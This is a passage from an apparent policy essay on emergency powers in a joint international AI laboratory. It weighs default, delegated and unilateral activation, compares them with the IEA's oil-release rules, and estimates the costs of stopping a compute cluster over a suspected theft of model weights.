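Suppose the transfer turns out to be only a backup, and the cluster is idle for six hours. At the €120 million a week estimated earlier for a €25 billion laboratory, the stop costs about €4.3 million. If losing the model to a thief would cost €5 billion, the stop is worthwhile when the chance of a real theft is more than 4.3 ÷ 5,000, or about 1 in 1,200.

Even if the rule caused one false alarm a week, the total cost would be about €220 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one theft every 22 years. This result depends heavily on the invented value of the model, but even at a tenth of that value, the rule would be worthwhile if it prevented a theft about every two years. The calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may start looking for ways around the rule if their work stops every Sunday for no reason.

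Default activation will probably produce the most false alarms of the four designs. A fresh vote will produce the fewest, but it will also miss the most emergencies that move quickly. With delegated or unilateral power, the balance between false alarms and missed emergencies depends as much on the head's character as on the rules.

Governments can repair much of the damage from releasing oil too early or too late, unlike the damage from a stolen model. They can buy back oil they released too early, and a late release means higher prices for a time.

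The calculation supports a low threshold only for steps the laboratory can undo. If the head responded to the same alert by deleting every copy of the weights, a false alarm would do as much harm as the theft. The rules should therefore require stronger evidence for drastic measures, whichever design the members choose.

### Is delegated activation a unilateral power?

People who want to abolish the head's unilateral powers can argue that delegated activation does this, because the head decides only when to start, as Helga Steeg did at the IEA in 1991.

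A sceptic can answer that this only hides the head's power. One person still decides at 02:35 whether the evidence amounts to suspected theft, and nobody can overrule that decision before it takes effect. If the plan also covers "any serious threat to the laboratory", the head can justify almost any action by calling something a threat.

The supporters are right under the definition used here, because a unilateral emergency power includes choosing the measures. But the sceptic is right that one person still judges the facts. How much this matters depends on the list of measures. A head who may only disconnect one cluster for 24 hours has little room for abuse, but one who may withdraw the model from any user could cut off a member government at a critical moment and claim it was a precaution.

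A laboratory's head would also have more power than Steeg did. Governments could have ignored a senseless notice from her, but a laboratory's machines execute the first valid command they receive. The members could restore part of that check by requiring a second person, such as a duty officer appointed by the board, to confirm any order beyond a short stop. This would add a few minutes, and both people could still be wrong.

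### What if the head fails to act?

A head who does nothing in an emergency may be just as dangerous as one who does too much, although most worries about emergency powers concern the second. The head may fear losing ground to competitors, may not want to admit that the laboratory's security has failed, or may misjudge the situation, as OpenAI's leaders did when they resumed the tests in July. Default activation helps in these cases, provided that the alert goes off, while delegated activation and a unilateral power do not.

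Under Article 21 of the IEA's treaty, any member can bring such a case to the board, but the process can take nine days, and Sweden could not win a majority when it tried in 1979.

A laboratory could adopt a faster version. Any member could demand that the head stop a run, the head would have an hour to comply or explain the refusal, and the board would meet within three hours. But the member would still need a majority, so its demand could fail, as Sweden's did. A stronger rule would let any three of the nine members stop a run for 24 hours unless a large majority voted to continue. Forethought's proposed kill switches would go further if each leader could use one alone.

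Three governments that wanted more computing time for their own researchers could use such a right as a bargaining tool, by imposing costs of €17 million a day. The members could limit each government to two requests a year, but a government that had used both might then be unable to make one in a real emergency.

A member also has to know that something is wrong before it can demand a stop, and the Australian authorities did not hear about the intrusion into their own website for about three months. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. A joint laboratory could give similar access to inspectors who report to all the members at once, and bar the head from redacting what they tell the board. The inspectors could then trigger a request that the head would rather avoid, but a host government that controlled the site could still keep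 them out.
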